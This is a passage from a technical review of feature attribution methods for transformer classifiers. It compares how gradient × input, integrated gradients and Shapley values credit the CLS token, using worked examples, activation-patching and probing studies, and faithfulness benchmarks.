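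- Gradient × input matches the slopes of the network when all the multipliers are equal and just below 1.
- Integrated gradients matches the slopes on average as the shared multiplier runs from 0 to 1.
- KernelSHAP, SHAP's standard procedure, minimises the squared error in the output over Shapley-weighted coalitions, where every multiplier is 0 or 1.

The additive classifier is linear in its multipliers, $y = 3.0\,\xi_{\mathrm{CLS}} + 0.3\,\xi_1 - 0.2\,\xi_2$, so a linear fit gives the same coefficients in every neighbourhood. Fixing CLS sets its multiplier to 1, which makes the 3.0 part of the constant. For curved functions, Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear function fits the network in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between the network and the closest linear function.

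They also tested this on small networks trained on tables of health and credit data. When they changed features by setting them to zero, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input were best at identifying the unimportant ones. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were best. Gradient × input therefore did best in the same test as KernelSHAP, as expected from Ancona and colleagues' classification. Neither the networks nor the data resemble those of a text classifier, though, and the tables contain nothing like a CLS token.

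Their framework also leaves out Grad-CAM and FullGrad, but it extends naturally to gradient × activation if one treats the later layers as a function of the vectors at layer $\ell$. The approximation then applies to networks whose internal vectors have been shrunk slightly, and there may be no sentence that produces such vectors.

### When CLS and a word multiply

Now let the output be the product of the two embeddings, with CLS at 2 and a word at 1. The output is 2. The slope is 1 for CLS and 2 for the word, so gradient × input gives 2 to each, for a total of 4.

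The excess follows from the shape of the function. The signed scores add up to the rate at which the output changes when one scales the whole input by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{d\lambda} f(\lambda x)\Big|_{\lambda=1}$$

Scaling both factors of a product by $\lambda$ multiplies the product by $\lambda^2$, so its rate of change with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ is twice the output. With three factors, the rate would be three times the output. Real attention layers contain such products, which is one reason conservation fails in them.

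With a baseline of zero and both tokens as players, neither token changes the output alone, so each gets a Shapley value of 1. If CLS is fixed, the word gets 2 and the base value is 0. Gradient × input gives CLS a score of 2, so the base value no longer matches that score as it did in the additive case. The word's Shapley value also now depends on whether CLS is a player. It is 1 if CLS is a player and 2 if CLS is fixed.

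Each set of scores gives a linear function that can be checked against the product. The gradient scores give $2\xi_{\mathrm{CLS}} + 2\xi_w - 2$, with the constant chosen to match the actual output, and the Shapley scores with both players give $\xi_{\mathrm{CLS}} + \xi_w$.

| Change to the input | Actual output | Gradient × input line | Shapley line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both embeddings scaled to 90% | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
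| Word withheld | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both withheld | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Gradient × input is better for the small change, as the fourth view predicts. It also gives the exact effect of withholding the word, which people often expect the Shapley value to measure. The Shapley value is 1 because it averages the word's effect when CLS is already present (2) and when it is not (0). Occlusion, which gives 2, is the right method for finding out what happens if this word is removed from this sentence.

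No pair of scores could match every row. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if removing any set of $n$ features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. For the product, $n = 1$ requires each score to be 2, but $n = 2$ requires the two scores to total 2. Ancona and colleagues, who defined the condition, prove that none of the five methods they compare can satisfy it for all $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same scores. The Shapley value was not among the five, but it can't meet both requirements for the product either.

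They measured how closely the sums follow the actual drops in image and text classifiers of the time, using 100 random feature sets of each size. Occlusion was best for very small sets, and integrated gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of many features. In a very shallow classifier of IMDB film reviews, all the methods nearly coincided, because each word contributed almost independently of its context. The fourth view's accounting works under these conditions, but one shouldn't expect such independence in a transformer, because the purpose of attention is to let words depend on their context.

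*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features in such cases. It argues that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. In the product, CLS and the word would share a group score of 2, which would not need to be split between them.

### When the output is flat

Let the output be $\min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1.5$. The sum is 3, so the output is capped at 1 and gradient × input is zero for both inputs. The Shapley value gives 0.5 to each, since whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 to each. Occlusion gives zero to each, because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

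The zeros correctly describe the effect of a small change or of removing one input. They do not explain why the output is 1 and not 0, and the Shapley value is the better answer to that question. However, its 0.5 does not mean that raising $a$ would raise the output. If $a$ were CLS and stayed in every input, the base value would already be 1 and the word $b$ would get zero. Fixing CLS can therefore remove credit from a word that would be enough on its own to produce the output.

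The Shapley value can also be zero when the gradient is not. For $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, the slope is $-\pi$, but the output is zero whether the input is present or absent, so the Shapley value is zero. Han and colleagues use functions of this type to show that switching inputs on and off can miss a model's behaviour entirely.

### Can the view excuse a wrong answer?

The main objection to the fourth view is that it would count every score as correct, since any score measures something. An alphabetical ranking of the tokens correctly shows which token comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would call it an explanation of the classifier.

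Han and colleagues offer a partial safeguard called model recovery. If the network is a simple model of the kind used for the explanation, the explanation should return that model. In the additive classifier, the correct weights are 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A chart of attention weights would fail because it omits the residual path and shows 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The plain gradient passes. Gradient × input and KernelSHAP both return the weights times the inputs, so strictly both fail. Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss fixes this for linear models. The test can detect a bad score, but it doesn't distinguish between the two charts in dispute.

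Their advice on choosing a method raises a difficulty for both scores. They recommend methods based on small continuous changes for continuous inputs, and on/off methods for binary inputs. For inputs with many separate values, they consider none of the existing methods in their framework suitable. Text is this last kind of input, since a writer can replace "superb" with "dreadful" but can't change "superb" by 10%. The embeddings are continuous, so the gradient is well defined, but it measures the effect of moving towards vectors that no text produces. The problem is worse for CLS, which has the same value in every text.

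### Which Shapley question?

Shapley values also come in several versions, which the fourth view treats as one. The uniqueness theorem applies once someone has defined the value of each coalition, but it doesn't determine how to define that value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the common definitions give very different results. Baseline Shapley replaces absent features with fixed reference values. Random-baseline Shapley averages the baseline results over references drawn from a distribution. Conditional Shapley uses the model's average output given the features present, an average that ViT Shapley's fine-tuning approximates.

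Conditional Shapley can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In one of their examples, the model returns $y^2$ and never uses $x$, but $x = 5$ occurs in the data only when $y = 5$. The output at that point is 25, and the average is about 2.5. Either value is enough to predict the output, so each feature gets half the difference, about 11.25. Likewise, for a linear diabetes model that used only three of ten measurements, conditional Shapley gave nonzero scores to the seven unused ones, while baseline Shapley gave them zero.

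In a text classifier, a word the network ignores could thus receive credit because it tends to occur with a word that matters. The conditional score measures the information a token provides, whether or not the network uses that token. This supports the third view's score of zero for CLS, but only as a measure of information.

Baseline Shapley requires the analyst to choose a reference, which Sundararajan and Najmi treat as a useful freedom. A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation only in terms of things they can change, such as getting a diploma. The analyst can provide one by setting the baseline's age to the applicant's own. Fixing CLS is justified in the same way, because a writer can change the words but not CLS. This reason doesn't apply to someone debugging the network, who can change CLS.

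Even with the reference fixed, it may be unclear which attribution is right. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at 5 and 1 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_2$, the input that sets the minimum. Sundararajan and Najmi give the Shapley scores as 2.5 and −1.5, and find neither method obviously superior. Those scores seem to be mistaken. They would follow if an absent input were left out of the minimum, but replacing it with zero gives each input a score of one half. The two methods disagree even after this correction, so the example still holds.

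Researchers have not settled on one version since. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and causal methods as common ways to fill in missing features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) chooses the conditional version, arguing that the baseline and marginal versions overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. But anyone asking what the network does with CLS is presumably interested in the model's algebra.

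A method can be called "Shapley" without withholding any token from the model. In one of their methods, Eggen and colleagues define a coalition's value as the sum of its tokens' attention weights from CLS, each multiplied by the positive part of its gradient. Since this value is a sum, each token's Shapley value is just its own term. The result is still a Shapley value, but of a game defined with gradients, which they acknowledge is a proxy for the original game.

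### Reading one score as the other

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly attribution scores can mislead a user who asks one question and computes the answer to another. The user in the paper wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for conservation, here relative to the average baseline output. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

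One feature is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take two functions:

- $f_1$ is 0 up to $x = 0.5$, then follows $x - 0.5$.
- $f_2$ follows $x$ up to 0.75, then falls as $1.5 - x$.

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input, so any complete method must give both a score of 0.5. But their gradients at the input differ (1 and −1), because raising $x$ slightly from there increases the first output and lowers the second.

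The theorem extends this to many features. For any local behaviour and any Shapley score, a sufficiently rich class of models includes a model with both, as long as the baseline includes values away from the input. So someone using the score to decide between two behaviours can't be sure of doing better than guessing at random. By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one when the changes are small enough.

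If CLS is fixed, its baseline equals its input, so the theorem's condition fails. This case is more extreme than the ones the theorem covers, because CLS scores zero whatever the classifier, even in the additive classifier, where its slope was 1.5. Reading the zero as "the classifier does not respond to CLS" would be a mistake, and the fourth view should include this warning. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made a similar mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

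The proof supports gradient charts less than it seems to, because it concerns the gradient vector, while a chart reduces that vector to one number for each token. A signed score can be zero even when the output is very sensitive to the token, because the vector's positive and negative entries can cancel.

The theorem is also about the worst case, and a trained network is not an arbitrary function. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods show whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by changing the feature directly, by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around the input,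 sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The results are only a warning about what to expect for CLS, because none of the networks was a transformer.

According to more recent theory, both families of explanation can be uninformative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point does not constrain the function's values a short distance away. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature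 are known to be small, and SHAP does if the trees are known to be shallow. The developer can also make an explanation informative by showing that it holds throughout a region around the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then querying the model directly, which can take many evaluations. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 to test whether a model responds to a 5% change in ten features, assuming its output can't change faster than its input. That test would have no false positives and would detect over 90% of real effects. For CLS, the direct approach can take much less computation, because one can pick a layer, replace a single vector and rerun the rest of the network.

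## Test by intervention: what the classification token carries at each layer

If a high CLS score at some layer means that the CLS vector there encodes the class, it should be possible to identify the class from that vector without an attribution score. Researchers have tested this by cutting CLS off from the rest of the network, decoding its vector, and replacing the vector with one from another input. Most of the data come from image classifiers, and they support this interpretation only near the end of the network.

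A reader can take a tall CLS bar at a given layer to mean any of three things:

- Sensitivity: a small change to the CLS vector at this layer would change the logit.
- Content: the CLS vector at this layer is enough to tell which class is correct.
- Cause: the prediction would have been different if CLS had held another input's vector at this layer.

A large gradient shows only that the logit is sensitive to the CLS vector. Even if the class can also be decoded from that vector, a high saliency score doesn't prove that the contents of CLS caused the prediction. Suppose the vector has two entries. The first is 1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 3 for every sentence, and the later layers add it to the logit. Gradient × activation gives CLS a score of 3, and the class can be read from the first entry, but replacing the vector with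 the one from another sentence doesn't change the logit.

### Cutting CLS off until the last block

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) altered a trained 12-block Vision Transformer. In the first 11 blocks, the patches could attend only to each other. CLS went through the same blocks alone, so its vector after block 11 was identical for every image. CLS joined the patches in block 12, and the classifier then read it as usual.

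A second test used the unaltered network and applied its classification head, which normally reads CLS, to the final vector of one patch at a time, without retraining. The table gives the classification accuracy in both tests on the ImageNet validation images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Test | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
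|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS joins the patches only in block 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Head applied to a patch, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Head applied to the best patch | 80.16% | 95.65% |

A single round of attention was therefore enough for CLS to collect most of the information needed for classification. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that CLS gathers information about the whole image mostly in the last layer rather than gradually through the network.

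This result is hard to reconcile with the first view one layer before the readout. In the altered network, the CLS vector that enters block 12 contains no information about the image, but it still has its residual path to the head, so its gradient could be as large as before. Ghiasi and colleagues did not compute gradient scores, but the structure of the network allows a high score for a vector that is the same for every image.

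The experiment shows that CLS can do without image content before block 12, but not that the unaltered network makes no use of it. Information that CLS collects earlier may duplicate what it could get from the patches later. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since the correct class can still rank first after its logit falls sharply. But the loss of 5.6 percentage points may overstate the role of earlier CLS content, because block 12 was not trained on such CLS vectors.

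The second test shows the reverse case, in which tokens carry class information that the logit does not depend on. The final patch vectors have zero gradient and no training signal of their own, yet the head gets the right class from an average patch three times out of four. Ghiasi and colleagues explain this by comparing the last block to average pooling, which leaves roughly the same information at every position. A last-layer chart with a single bar for CLS therefore correctly shows which token the logit depends on, but it does not show which tokens contain class information.

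### Decoding the class at each layer

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the final classification matrix to the vectors at every layer. For each vector, this gives a score for every class, and they recorded how high the correct class ranked:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

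With 1,000 classes, a correct class in eleventh place gives $r = 0.99$, so the average can be high even when the model often ranks other classes above the correct one. In all seven variants tested, the average rose over the blocks for both CLS and the image patches, with more variation among the patches.

They then blocked parts of the attention in one variant. In the unaltered network, 60.73% of the patch vectors in the last block ranked the correct class first. Removing attention between the patches and CLS left this share unchanged, but preventing patches from attending to other patches reduced it to 0.12%. The patches can therefore build their class information from one another without CLS, which fits the result of Ghiasi and colleagues.

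Some of this information has no effect on the prediction. In the same model, 95.58% of the images had at least one patch that ranked the correct class first, although the classifier was right on only 81.71%. Some of these matches could be due to chance, since each image has many patches, but the rate was also well above that of a model with random weights. At least some misclassified images therefore have the correct class encoded in a patch vector that the readout does not use.

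A more common way to decode a vector is to train a new linear classifier, called a probe, on it. Vilas and colleagues trained probes for every position and layer, and in some of the inner layers the probes identified the class more accurately than the model's own matrix did. But when they removed patches from the input, a patch's probe score did not significantly predict how much the model relied on that patch. A probe can use any pattern that separates the classes, including patterns the later layers discard.

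With that caution, probes also suggest that CLS gets its class information late. Lu and colleagues trained probes to predict ImageNet classes at each layer of CLIP, which uses the final CLS vector to compare an image with a text. CLS gave lower accuracy than patch tokens in the middle layers and overtook them only in the last layers. The patch probes had some advantage because they used the average of the patch tokens, which pools information from across the image, but this does not explain why CLS overtakes them in the last layers.

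Their masking experiment supports the idea that CLS is still collecting information at this stage. In the final layers, they replaced the attention sinks with nearby ordinary patches. The model then ranked the correct photograph for a caption first 37.5% of the time, up from 35.3%.

CLS also differs from the patches in ways that have little to do with the class. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between CLS and patch vectors before and after each operation in several large models. The LayerNorm before attention lowered the similarity to near or below zero, and attention raised it again. The separation was strongest in the first blocks and near the end. They suggest that it arises early on because CLS starts as a learned constant, and later because training gives the two types of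 token different roles.

LayerNorm can separate CLS from the patch tokens because their largest entries lie in different dimensions, increasingly so with depth. Ranking CLS against the patches by norm therefore compares vectors with different scales in different dimensions. Marouani and colleagues also gave CLS and the patches separate normalisation weights, which pushed them further apart. A linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%, while the average score for labelling image regions rose from 64.5 to 65.6. Making CLS more distinct from the patches therefore does not necessarily improve classification.

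In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) probed a BERT model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ in one noun. For example, "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers", but "holding flowers" implies "holding plants". The model has to work out how the two nouns are related and reverse the answer if the sentence contains "not".

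Probes trained on the vectors of CLS and the two nouns in all 12 layers could recover both the relation between the nouns and the final answer. At the noun positions, they could recover both from the first layer onward. At CLS, they could recover the relation only from layer 3 and the answer only from layer 5. Each probe was trained and evaluated on the same examples, but a control with random labels makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation. So in this model, CLS holds the answer well before the last layer.

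### Replacing the CLS vector

Activation patching, which has nothing to do with image patches, tests for cause directly. The analyst runs the model on a donor input and saves the CLS vector at layer $\ell$. During a run on a second input, the recipient, the analyst overwrites the CLS vector at that layer with the saved one and lets the remaining layers finish. If $x$ is the recipient and $x'$ the donor, the share of the difference between their logits that moves with the vector is

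$$T^\ell = \frac{y_c(x) - y_c\bigl(x;\ h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\ell \leftarrow h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\ell(x')\bigr)}{y_c(x) - y_c(x')}$$

The logits of "The acting is superb" and "The acting is dreadful" differ by 7.5. Suppose that replacing the first sentence's CLS vector at layer $\ell$ with the second's lowers the first sentence's logit from 4.0 to 1.0. Then $T^\ell$ is 3.0/7.5, or 40%.

The architecture determines $T$ at both ends of the network, so only the layers in between need an experiment. At the input embeddings, the two CLS vectors are identical, so $T^0 = 0$ however large the gradient is. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS vector, so $T^L = 1$.

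The simplified 12-layer network of the first view, with 100 tokens and uniform attention, suggests what to expect there. If two inputs differ in one word, swapping the CLS vector transfers about 3% of the logit difference halfway through the network and 51% one layer from the end. The later swap transfers only about half, despite CLS's 101-to-1 lead at that point, because the final layer collects evidence from the recipient's words again. The CLS vector can therefore contain a good deal about the class even if swapping it in the middle layers has a small effect.

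Gradient × activation would be a poor estimate of the effect even in a nearly linear network. For small differences between the two vectors, the change in the logit is approximately

$$\bigl(h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\ell(x) - h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\ell(x')\bigr)^\top \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\ell}$$

The signed score uses $h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\ell(x)$ instead of the difference, so it includes everything in the CLS vector that is the same across inputs, such as the constant 3 in the two-entry example.

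A swap that changes the prediction doesn't show which part of the vector caused the change. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses such swaps on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a whole vector can transfer several properties at once. A CLS vector might carry the donor's length or subject as well as its class, so donors that differ from the recipient in one word give the clearest results.

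No published study seems to report how often a BERT classifier's prediction follows a swapped CLS vector at each layer. In the closest experiments, Geiger and colleagues looked for an intermediate step of the computation, the relation between two nouns. They did trial swaps for CLS and both nouns in every layer, then ran about 7 million swaps at the most promising location, the second sentence's noun in layer 3. In one group of 98 examples, every swap had the effect expected if that vector stored the relation. A word's vector in that early layer therefore carried information that decided the answer.

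Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) extended this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to sentences with several quantifiers and modifiers, using a BERT that reads the class from CLS and is 88.5% accurate. They made a million swaps for each location, including CLS, in every layer except the last. For the relation between the two object phrases (such as "bread" and "stale bread"), the best location was an adjective's position in layer 4. Probes detected this relation at nearly every position they tried, but swaps showed that the model used it at only a few.

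This doesn't rule out an important role for CLS in the middle layers, because the swap criterion suits a vector that holds one part of the answer. A swap succeeds if the output is correct for the recipient's input with only its object phrases replaced by the donor's. If CLS already held the complete answer, the swap would often produce the donor's class, which would count as a failure whenever that class differed from the correct output.

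The same paper has a rare remark about attribution to CLS in a trained text classifier. Geiger and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a zero baseline and reported only the first layer, because scores in later layers tend to concentrate on CLS. They say this happens because the classifier reads CLS, as the first view would predict, but they give no figures for the concentration.

A more recent BERT study, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), overwrites 62 of the 9,216 values that a probe uses to tell human writing from machine writing. One set of swaps reversed the probe's classification of 47 of 750 texts (6.3%), which the paper attributes to redundancy. Because the values come from many layers at once and the classifier is an external probe, the result also doesn't show the effect of CLS at any particular layer.

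BERT's prediction of hidden words is a better analogy, because the model also reads that answer from one position, the mask token's. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed only the part of the mask token's vector that indicates whether the token is inside a relative clause. Changes in layers 5 to 8 of 12 affected whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, and in layer 7 they raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points. The vector at the position where the answer is read can thus affect that answer well before the last layer, though the experiment changed a grammatical feature rather than a class.

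Swaps also have more effect in the later layers of language models without a CLS token. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) finds minimal effects in the early layers of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models and strong effects in the late layers. In Llama, swaps had a substantial effect from the middle layers onward, and after late swaps, over 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the donor text.

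### What a tall bar supports at each depth

The evidence is uneven, and "last" in this table means the vector after the final layer:

| Claim about CLS | Early layers | Middle layers | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logit is sensitive to it | If the gradient is large | If the gradient is large | Always |
| It holds the class | Little or not at all | Partly, often less than words or patches | Yes |
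| It caused the prediction | Not at the input, and probably little soon after | Untested in BERT, largely dispensable in one image model | Always |

In the early layers, a high score for CLS mostly reflects the fixed embedding it starts from. New data could add the most support for the first view in the middle layers. In the BERT model studied by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, CLS already holds the answer by layer 5, but only swapping in the CLS vector from another input could show whether the prediction depends on it at that layer.

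After the last layer, CLS causes the prediction only as the last step in a causal chain. Replacing the final CLS vector of the "superb" sentence with that of the "dreadful" sentence lowers the logit by 7.5. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" at the input lowers it by the same amount, because changing the word changes the CLS vector. Each replacement accounts for the whole difference in the logit, so a chart that added the two would count the same effect twice.

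## Test by benchmark: whether faithfulness scores favour either family

Researchers usually compare attribution methods using faithfulness benchmarks, which change the input to test whether the high-scoring tokens affect the prediction most. Shapley methods tend to do well on these benchmarks, though a gradient method sometimes does almost as well. But the benchmarks mostly measure how well a method ranks the words, so they provide little evidence on whether CLS should get a high score or a zero.

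### How deletion and insertion tests work

The deletion and insertion tests used for ViT Shapley work the same way on text. In a deletion test, the analyst masks the words one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the classifier's output over all the steps, including the unmasked and fully masked text. A lower average is better. An insertion test restores the words in the same order, and a higher average is better.

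For "The acting is superb", the SHAP chart gave "superb" 2.6, "acting" 0.6, "The" 0.2 and "is" 0.1, with a logit of 4.0. If the words' effects simply add up, masking all four leaves 0.5. Deleting them from the highest score down gives logits of 4.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 1.46. The reverse order gives 4.0, 3.9, 3.7, 3.1 and 0.5, an average of 3.04. (Studies usually record the class probability, but logits keep the arithmetic simple.)

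The gradient × activation chart also puts "superb" first and "acting" second. If it orders the other two words the same way, it gets the same result, 1.46. Its score of 2.1 for CLS has no effect because the test never removes CLS. ViT Shapley's comparison also never removed CLS, and the perturbation tests that favoured Ali and colleagues' repair gave no separate result for CLS.

Adding CLS to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on how the analyst removes it. The gradient chart puts CLS first and the SHAP chart puts it last. The averages over six steps, for two ways of removing CLS, are:

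| Effect of removing CLS | Gradient × activation order | SHAP order |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the position still gathers information from the words | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| The output drops to the base value | 1.08 | 1.30 |

Lower scores are better, so SHAP scores best in the first row and gradient × activation scores best in the second. A deletion test that includes CLS therefore has the same problem as the third view, which is how to define the absence of CLS.

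The test also closely resembles the Shapley calculation, because each deletion step gives the output for one coalition, the words that remain. Averaging the drop from removing "superb" over every deletion order gives exactly its Shapley value, provided both calculations use the same replacement token and output. When the words' effects are additive, sorting by Shapley value also gives the lowest possible deletion average, since the largest drops come first. A gradient method doesn't run the model on masked inputs, so it can only estimate their outputs from the slope at the full text.

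Other benchmarks can favour gradients. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, under perturbations the analyst chooses. Gradients do better when the perturbation is small random noise, while Shapley values do better when it masks whole tokens. Han and colleagues found this pattern on tabular data. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses infidelity and deletion curves to compare gradient × input, occlusion and other methods on six language models. It scores the effect of each prompt token on a fixed response, so it doesn't test attributions to a classification token.

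### A comparison on BERT classifiers

Eggen and colleagues ran one of the more complete comparisons for text. They used BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and news articles by topic (AG News). Exact Shapley values are feasible only for short texts, so they also made a set of SST-2 sentences with at most 15 tokens.

They used three measures:

- Comprehensiveness: mask the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, add up the drops in the model's output and divide by five. Drops of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65 give 0.23, and higher is better.
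- Sufficiency: keep only those tokens, mask the rest and average the drops in the same way, with one more term for the fully masked text. Lower is better.
- F1: keep only the top 20% of tokens and score how well the new predictions match the original ones, from 0 to 1.

The exact Shapley method masks ordinary tokens and keeps the special tokens in place. The researchers' own methods need only one forward and one backward pass, because they play a substitute game on the attention weights. Let $M_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ places on position $j$, times the positive part of its gradient, averaged over all layers and heads. In the first game, a word's Shapley value is just its entry in the CLS row, $M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$, as the fourth view noted. In the second, a coalition's value is the attention its words pay one another, in both directions. A word on its own is worth $M_{ii}$. With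 $N$ players, the Shapley value simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac12\sum_{j\neq i}(M_{ij}+M_{ji}) + \frac1N\Bigl(M_{ii}-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{jj}\Bigr)$$

Each word gets half of the attention it shares with every other word, plus a small correction for self-attention. A third game counts only the stronger direction of attention in each pair. That value is fixed for each pair, so the same formula holds with the larger of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ in place of their sum. The researchers thought the maximum ruled out a similar shortcut, so for longer texts they estimated the Shapley values from 100 sampled coalitions. CLS is not a player in any of these games, and the second and third exclude its attention entirely.

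The table shows comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for the main methods. Grad-SAM, the method that deliberately excludes CLS, sums the same products over the whole attention matrix.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Attention from CLS, no gradient | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
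| Attention × gradient, between words | 0.166 / 0.178 | 0.125 / 0.213 | 0.102 / 0.187 |
| Attention × gradient, from CLS | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

SHAP also has the highest F1 on all three datasets, with 0.873, 0.859 and 0.936, against 0.845, 0.812 and 0.928 for attention × gradient from CLS. On the short sentences, SHAP and the exact Shapley values have nearly equal comprehensiveness, at 0.216 and 0.215. Overall, the methods that run the model on masked inputs score higher than the gradient methods.

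SST-2 and IMDb are exceptions. On SST-2, SHAP and the best gradient method are within each other's margins of error on both measures. On IMDb, the gradient method is clearly better on comprehensiveness and SHAP is clearly better on sufficiency. The division into families is also unclear, because the gradient method here is the CLS-row score, which Eggen and colleagues present as a Shapley method.

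The comparison omits gradient × input and gradient × activation for token vectors, so it doesn't test the score that ranks CLS first. It does show that attention from CLS helps find the words that matter. Restricting attention × gradient to the CLS row raises comprehensiveness on IMDb to 0.236, from 0.115 for Grad-SAM. This fits the first view's account of where the classifier reads its answer, although the method assigns all the credit to the words.

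A high-scoring CLS token could also displace a word in these tests. For the sentence "rarely has so much money delivered so little entertainment", the top 20% is two words, which are "little" and "money" for SHAP and "little" and "so" for the CLS-row score. If CLS were included in the ranking and came first, only one of each method's two words would remain in the top 20%.

Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures concern the model's output and may miss the value of an explanation of its internal workings. They know of no widely accepted way to measure that value. A defender of gradient × activation can therefore argue that the benchmark tests for something the score was not meant to show.

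Two comparisons from 2026 do little to settle the question. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, prefers integrated gradients to SHAP for a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. This is the reverse of what one might expect from the results above. But Kancharla judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, and found SHAP sensitive to how the inputs were configured. Kancharla also marks down attention rollout, a method that multiplies attention through the layers, partly for emphasising CLS and other structural tokens. Readers can reasonably judge by intuition whether "wonderful" matters in a review, but not how much a classifier depends on a token with no meaning, such as CLS.

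*Learning to Explain* (2026) compares a trained explainer with thirteen existing methods, including SHAP, integrated gradients and AttCAT. One of the thirteen is a version of LRP that stops at the final transformer block, while ordinary LRP continues to the input. A single ranking of such methods can be useful for word scores, but it would compare CLS scores taken at different depths, and the CLS token's share of the total can differ greatly between depths.

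### Molecule strings and random weights

A good explanation should change when the model's learned weights change. Hartog and colleagues tested eight methods for this, including integrated gradients, SHAP, attention rollout and AttCAT, on classifiers that predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The input is a text string for the molecule (carbon dioxide is "O=C=O"), with a start token, an end token and padding that makes all strings equally long.

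Chemists have lists of structural alerts, groups of atoms known to be linked to mutations. Integrated gradients, SHAP and one attention-gradient method gave these atoms about 20% of the total importance on average, and the other methods gave them similar or smaller shares. The alerts received about the same share when the model's weights were all random as when the model was trained. A chart that highlights a structural alert can therefore look right to a chemist even when the model has learned nothing about toxicity.

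The researchers also wrote each molecule as several strings and checked whether its atoms kept their scores. The scores changed substantially, by about as much in random models as in trained ones. Averaging over strings brought the methods closer together but did not change the alerts' share. Hartog and colleagues suspect the methods mostly measure how the string is split into tokens.

Their percentages are hard to compare across methods because they divided each score by the total for the full string, including the start, end and padding tokens. Integrated gradients and SHAP used padding as their baseline, so a padding token in the input should score zero under both, while other methods can give it a nonzero score. Two methods can therefore give the alerts different percentages even if they score every atom the same.

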